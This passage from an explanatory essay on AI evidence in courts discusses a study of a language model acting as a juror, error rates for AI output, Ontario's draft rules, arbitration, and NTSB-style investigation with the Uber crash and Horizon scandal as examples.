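| Gun fired the bullet | 61% | 12% | 69% | 62% |
| Gun fired the bullet, meaning "more likely than not" | 60% | 10% | 70% | 61% |
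| Gun fired the bullet, in Justice Department wording | 62% | 19% | 69% | 63% |

The model and the people gave fairly similar estimates of the chance that the defendant had fired the gun. The main difference was that the model seldom convicted when its estimate was about 60%, as the law arguably requires.

The researchers gave the model a 2016 report by scientific advisers to the US president before half of its responses. The report criticized firearms comparison and said the one well-designed study allowed for a false match rate as high as 1 in 46. When the model had the report, its responses were more cautious whenever the examiner declared a match. The report may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers also told the model in these cases that it was an expert juror.

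Pompedda and colleagues see this as a sign that AI could support legal decisions. But the case was fictional and had no right answer, so the experiment cannot show that the more cautious responses were more accurate. The model may only have shifted its answers toward the text it had just been given, as language models often do. A report praising firearms comparison might have made it more likely to convict. A more informative test would give a model testimony from cases where the truth is known and check whether it rates the wrong conclusions as less credible than the right ones.

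Using one AI system to judge another also seems circular, since the court must then decide whether to believe the second system. Testing can solve this problem by measuring how often the second system approves right and wrong answers. Suppose a face-matching program is right 90% of the time, and the second system approves 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Approval then raises the chance that an answer is right from 90% to about 95%. If both systems were trained on similar data and make the same mistakes, the second might approve 90% of the wrong answers too. Its approval would then leave the chance at 90%, but jurors might still find the agreement very persuasive.

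A language model is safer as an assistant whose work people can check. For instance, it could search a 300-page validation study for tests on dark images and give the page numbers. A lawyer could check those pages in minutes, but would find it harder to tell whether the model had missed any tests.

### Plain text and a stated error rate

A judge could also require a party to present AI output as plain text with an error rate, and without a name, face or voice. This proposal is not established practice. Federal judges could base such an order on their existing control over how parties present evidence, or exclude a misleading presentation under Rule 403.

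The closest experiments were on chatbots, and none took place in a trial. They suggest that limiting the length of an AI's testimony might achieve more than removing its face and voice. But even a length limit might make the testimony less persuasive without helping jurors spot its errors.

The restriction would remove little useful information in most cases, because a face match or a damages estimate is just as informative in print. Courts would need an exception when the sound itself is the evidence. For example, if a driver says a car's warning was too quiet to hear, jurors should hear the warning.

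A bare error rate may not help jurors much, since stating the algorithm's accuracy made no significant difference in Kokje and colleagues' face-matching experiment. The figure would probably be more useful if it described the search in the case, such as "We would expect a search this large to produce about ten wrong matches" instead of "99.999% accurate".

Judges need information from the parties to write such a summary, and draft civil rules in Ontario would help them get it. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that a judge could require a party to identify the AI system, its training data and its inputs, and to support its reliability. Judges could also ask for prompts, which may be confidential because they can reveal a lawyer's strategy. If a party kept them secret, the judge could exclude the evidence. Justice Peter Lauwers,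 who chairs the committee behind the draft, says that asking an AI to compare a worker's "lack of productivity" with that of colleagues would produce a different answer from asking about productivity.

### Arbitrators and accident investigators

Beale and Lawrence consider taking some disputes away from lay fact-finders through arbitration, in which the parties choose a private decision-maker whose ruling the courts will enforce. After a crash involving a self-driving car, the parties could choose someone who has worked on such cars. Beale and Lawrence suggest that a specialist would understand the data better and be less likely to treat the machine as a person.

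That is plausible, but they offer it as a hypothesis. Expertise can also bring overconfidence. For example, the professionals in Logg and colleagues' study ignored an algorithm's good advice and were less accurate as a result. An engineer who has spent years building driving software might be slow to see a fault that the whole industry shares.

Arbitration has other drawbacks. It lacks many of a court's procedural safeguards, and the results are often secret, so the next person harmed by the same software may never hear about an earlier ruling against it. Critics say that arbitrators tend to favor companies that give them repeat business. A consumer may have accepted arbitration in a contract long before the dispute arose, which weakens the argument that both sides chose the expert.

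Beale and Lawrence's other model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. Its investigators invite the companies involved to join the investigation and supply technical knowledge, rather than having two sides argue against each other. The agency can also subpoena evidence. Because it does not decide who is liable, companies have less reason to hide what went wrong.

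Specialists at the NTSB investigated the 2018 Uber crash and found that the car's software had trouble classifying the woman the car killed, partly because its developers had not trained it to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Beale and Lawrence doubt that a jury would have understood the causes as well as the agency did. No civil jury considered them, because Uber settled with the woman's family.

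The same cooperation creates a weakness, because the company under investigation is often the main source of information and no opposing lawyer challenges its account. The agency is also small, with about 400 employees and an annual budget of about $110 million when Beale and Lawrence wrote. It cannot compensate victims, and federal law keeps its conclusions about the cause of an accident out of lawsuits for damages. A similar agency also could not replace a criminal jury, which the US Constitution guarantees to people accused of serious crimes.

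An agency of this kind could still compare many cases at once, which juries cannot do. If independent investigators with legal powers had examined hundreds of Horizon shortfalls together, they might have noticed the pattern years earlier. The Post Office hired an outside firm, Second Sight, to investigate in 2012. But Second Sight could not compel the Post Office to produce documents, complained that it was withholding some, and lost the contract in 2015. Alan Bates and the other claimants learned much more after they sued, because the court could order the Post Office to hand over records of Horizon's known errors.
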